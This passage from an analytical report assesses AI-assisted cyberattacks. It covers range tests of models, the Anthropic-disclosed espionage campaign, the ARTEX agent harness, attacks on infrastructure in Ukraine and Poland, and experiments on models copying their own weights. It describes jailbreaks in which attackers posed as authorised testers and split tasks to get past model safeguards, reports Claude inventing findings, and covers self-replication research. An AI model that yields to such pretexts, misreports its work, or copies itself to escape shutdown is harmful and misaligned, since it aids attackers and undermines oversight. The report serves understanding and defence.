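Cooling Tower reproduces the route through office systems to industrial controls. Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the office part, but it completed three of its later attempts. The range reproduces the other obstacles less well. It has no active defenders, so no operator notices a strange reading and switches to manual control. It represents a single installation, so it cannot show whether an attack would work on a plant with different equipment. AISI's posts on Mythos Preview do not report how much knowledge of the process the last steps require, and they mention no independent safety system. The completed attempts are therefore good evidence that a model can reach and attack the controls of a weakly defended plant, but poor evidence that it could cause lasting damage. Human attackers have disrupted real plants and grids, so these obstacles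 can be overcome.

### Weak networks and missing defenders

In their joint test, UK AISI and the US CAISI listed how The Last Ones is easier than a real network. It has no defenders or defensive tools, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. It also contains a deliberately built path to the target. They therefore limited their conclusion to small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks that an attacker has already entered.

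The lack of defenders is probably the more important limitation. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone, an attacker would have an 81% chance of being noticed before the end. Real agents also make many failed attempts, each of which may leave traces. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. The range is much more like a small waterworks where nobody reads the logs until Monday than a bank with a security team on duty all night.

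A range has a deliberate path through it, so an agent that searches long enough can always succeed, whereas a well-kept network may offer no way through. Still, real systems contain plenty of weaknesses that nobody planted. AISI staff spent two weeks using models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes and found several real ones. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were mostly attacks on individual products, and neither model solved any in the hardest category. Irregular's difficulty ratings are only a rough guide, since Astra solved more of the "hard" challenges (39%) than the "medium" ones (30%).

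Few published tests include any defences. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a Windows office network with endpoint protection, software that watches each computer for signs of attack. The agents started inside the network and had to complete a chain of nine or ten tasks, such as obtaining an administrator's credentials and reading a restricted file. They did better with an expert's plan than with their own, but they often failed with either.

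That is weaker evidence for the value of defences than it appears. Mamun and colleagues attribute the failures largely to badly formed commands, an unstable test environment and mistakes with passwords. In the simpler of their two scenarios, the agent's first task was to turn off the protection on a machine where it already had administrator rights. The experiment therefore tested agents against installed software much more than against people who respond, and the researchers describe how agents perform against responsive defences as a knowledge gap.

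Irregular's results are a better indication of how much defenders might matter. In its set of narrower tasks, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and every time at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. At avoiding detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. The whole set had only 22 tasks, and only a handful tested this, but the result suggests that models are improving faster at attacking than at hiding. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

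AISI has wanted more realistic defences in its ranges since at least February 2025, when Ghanem described defensive tools as part of their design. The ranges it used in 2026 had no such tools. In April AISI promised tests with active monitoring, endpoint protection and real-time incident response, but it announced no results from such a range in its posts up to late October.

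## Case reports and counts: attacks by people using AI

Criminals and spies have been using AI agents to attack real, defended networks since at least 2025. These attacks are more realistic tests than exercises on a cyber range, but outsiders know much less about them because victims often cannot tell which tools an attacker used and investigators usually publish only a summary.

### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

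In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company attributed the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic did not name the victims.

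The attackers built a harness around Claude Code, mostly from common open-source hacking tools. A person chose each target, and Claude then surveyed the network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers posed as a security company doing authorised tests and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

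Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in at only four to six important points in each campaign, for example to decide which data to take. Such a percentage depends heavily on how the work is measured. If a model runs 2,000 commands and a person makes five decisions, the model carries out 99.75% of the steps, but the person still chooses the victim and what to steal. Anthropic's estimate may also leave out work that the group did by hand or with another company's model, because Anthropic could see only what went through its own accounts.

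Claude slowed the attackers down by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as new discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

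Security researchers objected that nobody outside the company could check the account. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders look for the same attackers in their own records). Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised this omission and pointed out that existing defences detect the open-source tools involved. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much useful work out of a model that often refused other users' requests or gave them misleading answers. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it presented Claude as a tool for defenders too.

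These objections cast more doubt on the 80–90% figure than on the basic account. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, completed an average of half the steps of AISI's office range without help. An earlier model could plausibly have done most of the routine work while people checked its results and made the main decisions.

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI to carry out an attack, and no longer in technical skill. The sample includes only people who were caught misusing Claude, so it leaves out attackers who used only downloaded models.

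### ARTEX, a free harness for attacks

The espionage group had to build its own harness and deceive a company that could monitor and close its accounts. By the summer of 2026, attackers could avoid both problems. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose users can remove the safeguards and run it where no provider sees them. Some had found that they could get the model's help just by telling it they were protecting their own company. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs in circulation were not very good, and that attackers generally lacked the skill to use AI for a massive increase in scale.

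ARTEX supplied some of that skill. It is an open-source harness for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), released on 13 November, the user types a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents turns it into commands and carries them out with little further help. ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT or various open-weight models. The cheap DeepSeek Flash models were the most common on the attackers' copies that investigators examined. These models had no visible safeguards when the user described the job as a penetration test, much the same excuse that had worked on Claude a year earlier.

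According to the FBI, ARTEX came out in July 2026 and attackers were using it by August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August and reports that the developer is Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. Li denied responsibility for other people's crimes and withdrew the code in October. By then copies were circulating, and there is also a commercial version.

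The withdrawal seems to have had little effect. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, reports 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the code was removed from its original site. The FBI's notice gives a figure of just over 1,600 in early November. Neither figure measures attacks, since one console can run many or none, and some consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

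The FBI described two campaigns in some detail. In one, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they went through customers of ConnectWise, whose cloud backup service holds data for many organisations. The FBI wrote that this attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream tenants, the separate accounts of those customers' clients. In the copy that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced on 19 November, the attack resulted only in "attempted sign-ins" to the same number of tenants. Under that wording, the attackers may have got into all, some or none of the accounts.

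Most of the weaknesses on the FBI's list are familiar, such as weak administrator passwords and services that require no login. The agents were especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. In at least some cases, endpoint protection blocked them when they tried to reach the servers that manage a whole Windows network. AISI's ranges had no such protection, so these cases add evidence that ordinary defences can stop an agent partway through an attack. However, the agents had also listed machines that lacked a particular protection product, so if a company protects only some of its computers, agents may target the rest.

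### What the American and British agencies reported

On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to similar tools. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. People still set the objectives and choose the targets in these attacks. Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) points out that the bureau listed 102 internet addresses connected with the activity but named no victims. The FBI also did not say how many campaigns there were, or whether any infrastructure operator lost more than data.

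Both FBI notices use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what nearly everyone else calls AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a Trump administration executive order requires the term. It covers the cheap DeepSeek models as well as the most advanced ones, so its use doesn't indicate how advanced the attackers' technology is.

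CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations. It named ARTEX and four similar tools. In CISA's view, these tools let attackers work faster, attack more organisations and try more routes into each, without changing their techniques or the flaws they target.

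A CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The article also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Justice and Agriculture, among others, but gives no evidence that AI was involved in each one.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It found that attackers were combining tools like ARTEX with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

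This was a change from earlier in the autumn. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the same on 3 November. The NCSC's later finding may reflect only the time victims take to notice and report break-ins.

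AI-assisted attacks could also rise while the total stays the same. If a gang that used to make 100 attacks a year by hand now makes 100 with ARTEX, AI-assisted attacks rise from zero to 100, but there are no more victims than before. The NCSC gave no figures that would rule this out. Its older count of "nationally significant" incidents held fairly steady at four a week between October 2025 and a conference in 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). But that count stops before the autumn and includes only the most serious cases.

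One reported case may be an exception to the finding that nothing was new. Greig reports that, according to Amazon, Chinese hackers used Cairn, a tool similar to ARTEX, in break-ins at several Asian universities and allegedly discovered a zero-day with it. A single alleged case doesn't contradict the NCSC's description of the attacks it had seen, but the benchmark results make the allegation believable.

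### How investigators recognise AI

The FBI lists several signs of an AI agent: it makes decisions very fast, quickly changes requests that fail, and immediately uses any password it finds. In ARTEX attacks, the tool's name sometimes appears in file names or in the labels that software sends when it connects to a server.

These signs are useful leads, but they prove little on their own. Conventional hacking scripts are fast too, and an attacker can easily change a label. The FBI warns that some attackers replace theirs with reassuring words such as "authorized", so an investigator who searches for the ARTEX name will miss them.

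Evidence from the attacker's side is stronger. A model provider can read its own records, as Anthropic did in 2025, and investigators sometimes get into a server the attackers used. Even then, they may not learn how much of the work AI did, as with the October attacks on firewalls running PHP.

Proof that an attacker used AI would not show that AI caused the break-in. Someone who used an agent to get in through an unprotected portal might have found the same portal by hand a week later. To show that AI has increased the number of break-ins, investigators would need to use the same method to record attackers' tools in a representative set of cases from before and after agents became common. The FBI, CISA and the NCSC gave no such figures in their notices.

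### Japan's surge in breach reports

Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reported figures from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission counts reports of unauthorised access to personal data from businesses other than financial and telecommunications firms. The April–August figure below is the total minus the September and October figures, and the daily rates are calculated from the counts.

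| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The commission received an average of fewer than 200 reports a month from April to August, then 830 in 16 days, an increase too large for random variation to explain.

*Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, while Xinhua's article does not mention AI. The timing of the attacks fits the spread of ARTEX, and the PHP flaws are an unlikely explanation because the count ends four days before news of them leaked. But reports had already nearly doubled between April and August, mostly before the first known misuse of ARTEX, so something else also contributed to the rise.

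The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of break-ins. If an attacker gets into one company that runs online shops for 50 retailers, each retailer may have to report a breach. Headlines about hacking prompt companies to check their records, where they may find intrusions from months before. But an attack that shuts down a factory without exposing personal data would not appear in these figures. AI tools probably account for a good part of the October surge, but the figures don't show how much.

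The figure of 260 million people in Xinhua's headline, about twice Japan's population, is less informative because it includes the same person again each time another company loses their data. Six incidents affected more than 10 million people each, so they account for more than 60 million of the total.

Companies that help victims recover from attacks have seen a smaller rise. Greig cites their statements to Reuters that breaches over the previous month were 30% to 100% above last year's level. But these firms see only clients who can pay them, and Reuters reported that overwhelmed firms were turning victims away. Firms already at full capacity could not have recorded a fivefold increase even if there was one.

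### Exploited flaws and the time attackers need

CISA also keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists CVEs that attackers have used. It is a good guide to what to patch first but a poor measure of how many attacks there are, because each flaw gets one entry no matter how many companies it has been used against.

The catalogue could grow because of more attacks, better detection, or simply because researchers are publishing more flaws. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Entries can also come late. Jones (2026), in *Security after signatures*, writes that exploitation often begins before a flaw has a CVE or a place in the catalogue. (His employer, Darktrace, sells a product for detecting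 attacks that nobody has catalogued yet.)

Many of the autumn's attacks would never appear in the catalogue. The NCSC gives the examples of a forgotten key and an unprotected interface between two programs. These are usually mistakes in one organisation's setup, with no CVE and no patch for anyone else to install, so an attacker could use ARTEX to exploit many of them without adding an entry to the catalogue.

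The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, according to Google's security firm Mandiant. Most of that fall came before AI models could reliably write exploits, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

Such averages also make recent years look worse than they are. Suppose attackers first use four flaws 5, 10, 200 and 400 days after disclosure. The true average is 154 days, but anyone who calculates it a year after disclosure will count only the first three flaws and get 72 days.

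The FBI's figure of "under three hours" is the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. Canadian officials reported the same figure for incidents they had dealt with. The figure describes some of the attacks and is neither an average nor a comparison with people working by hand. It still shows defenders how little time they can have to respond.

### More attacks by familiar methods

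The NCSC and CISA agree that AI has mainly made familiar attacks faster and more numerous. The NCSC adds that ordinary good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. Good practice here means installing updates, requiring more than a password to log in, removing unneeded systems from the internet and giving each account only the access it needs. This fits the evidence from ARTEX well, since a company with no forgotten portals and with protection on every machine would have been a hard target for most of the attacks the FBI describes.

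But few organisations follow good practice everywhere, so preventable attacks can still do damage. Suppose a company has 200 systems reachable from the internet, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious mistake. A human attacker with time to check ten of them has a 5% chance of finding a way in, while an agent that checks all 200 has a 63% chance. The risk rises even though the company is no more careless than before, because thorough searching has become easy. This is what Horne meant when he warned in November that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale "once unimaginable".

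The same applies to a whole country. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, 1,000 attempts a month lead to ten break-ins and 10,000 lead to a hundred. To get back to ten, defenders would have to stop 99.9%. Ordinary security practice might achieve that, but only if the organisations that have neglected it for years suddenly adopt it.

Repair firms are already turning victims away, so a hospital or waterworks may have to wait for help that would have come quickly in a month with fewer attacks. This can happen even if attackers use only existing techniques.

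The NCSC regards the agents' noise as good news for defenders, while the FBI warns that the agents can finish an attack before anyone has time to organise a response. Both can be right, because noise during a three-hour attack helps only defenders who are watching at the time.

The FBI therefore recommends that organisations automatically cut off affected machines and cancel stolen passwords, and let people review the decision afterwards. This makes sense for office computers, but in a waterworks a false alarm could disconnect equipment that operators need, so engineers there have more reason to keep a person in charge of disconnecting machines.

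Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on. An attacker loses very little if their agent crashes a stranger's server, but a defender's agent that crashes a server causes an outage in the systems it is meant to protect.

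## The record of disruption to critical infrastructure

The FBI's warning about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure sectors mostly concerns break-ins and stolen data. Attacks that stop a power station or a pipeline are much rarer. An intruder at a utility may reach only the office systems, such as email and billing, or may reach the control systems that staff use to run the plant. Even then, the water or current may keep flowing as usual. News reports tend to call all of these incidents "attacks on critical infrastructure", although customers usually notice only the ones that stop the flow.

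### Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had got into the companies' networks at least six months earlier, when employees opened infected email attachments. They stole passwords for the remote connections to the control systems, which had no second login step, and studied how each company ran its part of the grid. During the attack, they used the operators' own software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations, striking all three companies within half an hour. They also wiped computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not get through.

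Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back in one to six hours. The control centres were still not fully working two months later.

On 17 December 2016, the same group attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv, and the city lost about a fifth of its power for a little over an hour. The US government identifies the group, known as Sandworm, as a unit of Russian military intelligence. This time the attackers had written a program, Industroyer, that could send commands directly to grid equipment, so nobody had to work the operator's controls by hand. Analysts at Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect the lines. That could have damaged equipment when crews restored power, but a programming mistake made this part fail. The second attack used much more sophisticated code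 than the first and caused a shorter blackout.

### NotPetya and Colonial Pipeline

The most expensive attack of the period mainly damaged office systems. On 27 June 2017, Sandworm released NotPetya, a worm that destroyed the data on every machine it infected. About ten weeks earlier, the attackers had first hidden a backdoor in an update of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Inside a company, the worm spread using stolen passwords and an exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched 105 days before the attack.

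The NotPetya malware spread within hours from foreign firms' Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. The shipping company Maersk took about ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide got into its office network using a leaked password for an old remote-access account that required no second login step. The first known login was on 29 April, and on 7 May the group encrypted office computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut down the pipeline because it could not rule out that the attackers had reached its controls. It paid a ransom of $4.4 million, about half of which the Justice Department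 later recovered, and began to restart the pipeline after five days. By then panic buying had helped empty thousands of filling stations.

DarkSide therefore stopped a pipeline without any known access to its control systems, and without needing to understand how a pipeline works.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* because the attackers demanded no ransom and tried only to cause destruction. The network they used largely matches that of Static Tundra, also called Berserk Bear, which the US government links to Russia's security service, the FSB.

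The attackers entered each of the 30 Polish wind and solar farms through a remote-access device that was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Many of the controllers behind these devices still had their factory passwords. The attackers wrecked these controllers, and the grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity. CERT Polska judged that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

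At the large heat plant, intruders had been active since March, although investigators could not confirm that they were the same people throughout. By December they controlled the plant's Windows network and started a wiper, a program that destroys data, on more than 100 computers. Endpoint protection software detected the wiper altering decoy files and stopped it. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly changed version, which also failed.

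The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they moved from a hacked wind farm into a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. Any device on this network could contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. The attackers used this controller to enter the plant's operational technology, which they explored for a week.

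On the morning of the 29th, the attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with a new password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Netresec, which sells network monitoring software, points out in *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* that an attacker with this kind of access needs no exploit, because ordinary commands are enough to stop the process. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the programs, so the interruption was short and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

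| Attack | Time inside beforehand | Furthest point reached | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months | Physical process | Power for about 225,000 customers, for one to six hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Months | Physical process | About a fifth of Kyiv's power, for just over an hour |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About ten weeks | Mostly office systems | Shipping, drug production and many other businesses, for days or weeks |
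| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Eight days | Office systems | A fuel pipeline, for five days |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least three weeks at some sites | Control systems | Remote control, while generation continued |
| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | Up to nine months | Office systems | No heat supply |
| Small Polish heat plant, 2025 | Eleven days | Physical process | A turbine and water treatment, briefly |

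The length and cost of these disruptions had little to do with how far the attackers got into the plants. NotPetya and the Colonial attack caused the longest interruptions, though neither depended on access to a power station's controls or a pipeline's pumps. In the three attacks that did reach the physical process, staff restored service within hours.

The private mobile network is the most worrying part of the Polish case for systemic risk. Differences between plants make it hard to damage many at once, but an attacker crossed from a wind farm to a heat plant through this shared service. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that its surveys found the same faulty configuration to be common in Poland, and that other countries probably have it too.

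### Intruders who used AI at infrastructure operators

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the company that supplies water to Monterrey, a large Mexican city, during a campaign against a series of Mexican government bodies. The attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse stolen data. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files recovered from the campaign, most of them attack scripts written by AI. One script, written entirely by Claude, was 17,000 lines long.

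The attacker had shown no interest in water systems. While surveying the network, Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the industrial controls and rated it an important target. It then read the manufacturer's manuals, compiled a list of likely passwords, and tried them on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems another way.

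Dragos concluded that AI had added speed but no new techniques. Claude identified a route to the control systems within hours of entering the office network, and building the attack tools took hours where people would have needed days or weeks. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice to buy more of it deserves some caution, but its main finding, that AI gave the attacker no special ability against industrial equipment, does little to promote its products. That finding covers models from the start of 2026. By May, a newer model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial plant.

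CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the wiper used on the manufacturer in the Polish attacks, because this part was in a different style from the rest and contained comments that made no sense. This part was meant to destroy files faster by overwriting only parts of them, but the method was much slower than overwriting everything. CERT Polska reports no similar signs of AI from the farms or the heat plants.

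The American agencies report more cases but in less detail. CISA has responded to infrastructure incidents, and Skinner reports that the FBI's list of sectors attacked with ARTEX includes energy and healthcare. On that list, an attack on a hospital's patient portal would count the same as one on its ventilation controls.

| Case | Part played by AI | Furthest point reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
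| Monterrey water company, January 2026 | Most of the technical work | Office systems, with a failed attempt on the controls | Dragos |
| Polish manufacturer, December 2025 | Probably part of a wiper | Office systems | CERT Polska |
| US infrastructure organisations, by November 2026 | Agents automated stages of the attacks | No level given | CISA |
| Energy and healthcare, since August 2026 | Attacks with ARTEX | No level given | FBI |

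None of these accounts describes AI helping anyone to stop a physical process. One reason may be that such attacks are hard to recognise. The smaller Polish plant at first blamed its stoppage on maintenance contractors and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. A utility that suffered a similar stoppage on a day with no other known attacks might never learn that it had been attacked.

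### Failures without an attacker

Accidents show how far a failure can spread through shared technology. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its endpoint protection software, which runs with deep access to Windows. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many could not restart, and technicians had to repair large numbers of them one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

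That is over half the estimated cost of NotPetya, even though the update was a mistake and destroyed no data. A hostile update sent the same way could have permanently wiped those machines. But an attacker would first have to take over the supplier's update system, as Sandworm did with M.E.Doc.

Several large outages occurred within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that email and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world on 11 November. Microsoft blamed a failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, and said that neither AI nor agents had caused the problem. *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) reports that some users had trouble for more than 24 hours.

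Two days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. The fault affected 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, said that two types of router were incompatible. By its account, moving one circuit from copper wire to fibre made the conflict worse, until the network had more messages than it could handle.

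On 17 November a network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communication also went down. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that systems had failed to restart after the patching that followed October's PHP alert. Both explanations could be true, since patching is maintenance, but only Clayton's connects the outage to flaws that AI had found.

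The government and the companies involved said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. The Polish plant is a reason to treat such early statements as provisional, but Microsoft and L3Harris have since given specific technical causes. Drawing on more than ten years of reporting on security, Whittaker (2026) writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that large outages almost never turn out to be attacks. He blames old technology and too little investment.

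If Clayton is right, AI can disrupt infrastructure even when no attacker uses it, by increasing the number of urgent patches. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of leaving an important system unable to restart. An organisation that installs an update monthly has an 11% chance of at least one such failure in a year. Installing one weekly raises that chance to 41%.

Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a faulty one. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of those computers first and waited, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. But each stage delays the patch further, and exploit code for the PHP flaws was circulating before the official fix. A waterworks that waits for its planned shutdown to install a patch is exposed for longer but is less likely to break its own pumps, which is a reasonable choice as long as outsiders cannot reach the pump controls.

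### Labour, code and knowledge of equipment

The 2015 attackers had to prepare attacks on three electricity companies and then carry them out at almost the same time. AI agents could do much of that work in parallel, and the Monterrey case suggests that they already save attackers days or weeks of work on office networks.

AI can also write the code. Industroyer needed programmers who knew how grid equipment communicates, and a single mistake kept its most dangerous function from working. The Polish attackers also made errors. At the farms, their automated attack stopped working through a whole section of a network as soon as it failed on one device. At the smaller heat plant, they could not connect to some of the motor controls because they had not found out where to reach them. An agent that can read an error message and try something else would probably have handled both problems. AI makes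 mistakes too, as the slow wiper shows, though that wiper came from whatever model was available in 2025.

In the Monterrey attack, Claude knew enough about equipment to identify the most valuable server without being told what to look for. The attacker therefore didn't need to know anything about waterworks, a requirement that until recently kept most criminals away from such systems. Claude never got far enough to need the harder knowledge of how the plant's process works.

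### Access, safeguards, motive and retaliation

Attackers still need a weakness to get in, even if they use AI agents, which search more thoroughly than people. In Monterrey, Claude tried default passwords and failed, while in Poland a default password let attackers into a working heat plant. A waterworks can change its passwords much faster than it can replace a pump controller.

Physical safeguards have worked well so far. Ukrainian crews closed the breakers by hand, and the Polish operators had saved copies of their control programs. But staff numbers limit how quickly operators can restore service this way. If a company has ten crews and each needs an hour per substation, 30 substations take three hours and 300 take 30 hours. Protective relays and relief valves don't depend on staff numbers, although the attackers in 2016 tried to switch the relays off.

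Few people want to black out a city, and AI does not change that. Criminals mostly want money, and stopping a pipeline hurt DarkSide's business. The group said publicly that it had not meant to cause trouble for society, lost control of some of its servers, and announced within about a week that it was closing down. States have more reason to sabotage infrastructure but also more to lose if their victims retaliate. The group that CERT Polska names had long spied on energy companies, so its move to destruction in December 2025 was an escalation that fear of retaliation did not prevent.

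Retaliation also requires knowing whom to blame. Investigators often recognise a group by the tools it reuses, and AI makes it easy to write new ones for every victim. Dragos could not connect the Monterrey attacker to any group it knew. A state could take advantage of this, although investigators will still identify some attackers through servers, stolen money and informants.

Attackers can stop a service without intending to, so the lack of a motive to disrupt infrastructure protects it less than it seems to. DarkSide wanted a ransom, but its attack ended up shutting off fuel to much of the East Coast. An extortion gang that sends AI agents after hundreds of companies may not know which of them runs a waterworks, and the operator may have to shut the plant down before anyone knows how far the intruders got.

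## Experiments on models that copy themselves to other machines

The attacker who broke into Monterrey's water company used Claude and GPT models that ran on their makers' servers, so either maker could have stopped its model by closing an account. That would not work against a model that copies itself onto the machines it breaks into, because each copy can keep running after the others are shut down.

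To spread like this, a model has to gain control of another machine, copy its weights there and run them. The new copy then has to do the same on a third machine, and enough copies have to survive while defenders look for them. The weights of a capable model take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and running them at a useful speed usually takes a powerful graphics processor (GPU), which most office and home computers lack.

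In almost every experiment so far, researchers have supplied at least one of these steps in advance, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which steps it covers.

### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues, at the organisation now called METR, tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks that a model might need to do to survive on its own, such as a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers called the overall ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", and developers soon used the term in their safety policies.

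A year later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. Each copied itself to a separate file system that it could already reach, so neither had to break in. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* pointed out statistical gaps in the study and answered "yes and no" to whether it was cause for concern. A programmer could write a short script that copies a model's files and starts the new copy, so the experiment mainly showed that the models could find their own files and fix problems during installation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a second Fudan study the smaller Qwen2.5 32B succeeded 70% of the time, again with direct access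 to the target.

In 2025, AISI used RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, to test the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, stealing model weights from a developer, installing them on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. AISI concluded that the five models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that they could do many of the stages and were improving quickly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. That standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would meet it. RepliBench tested the stages separately, so it did not measure whether a model could complete the whole process in one run.

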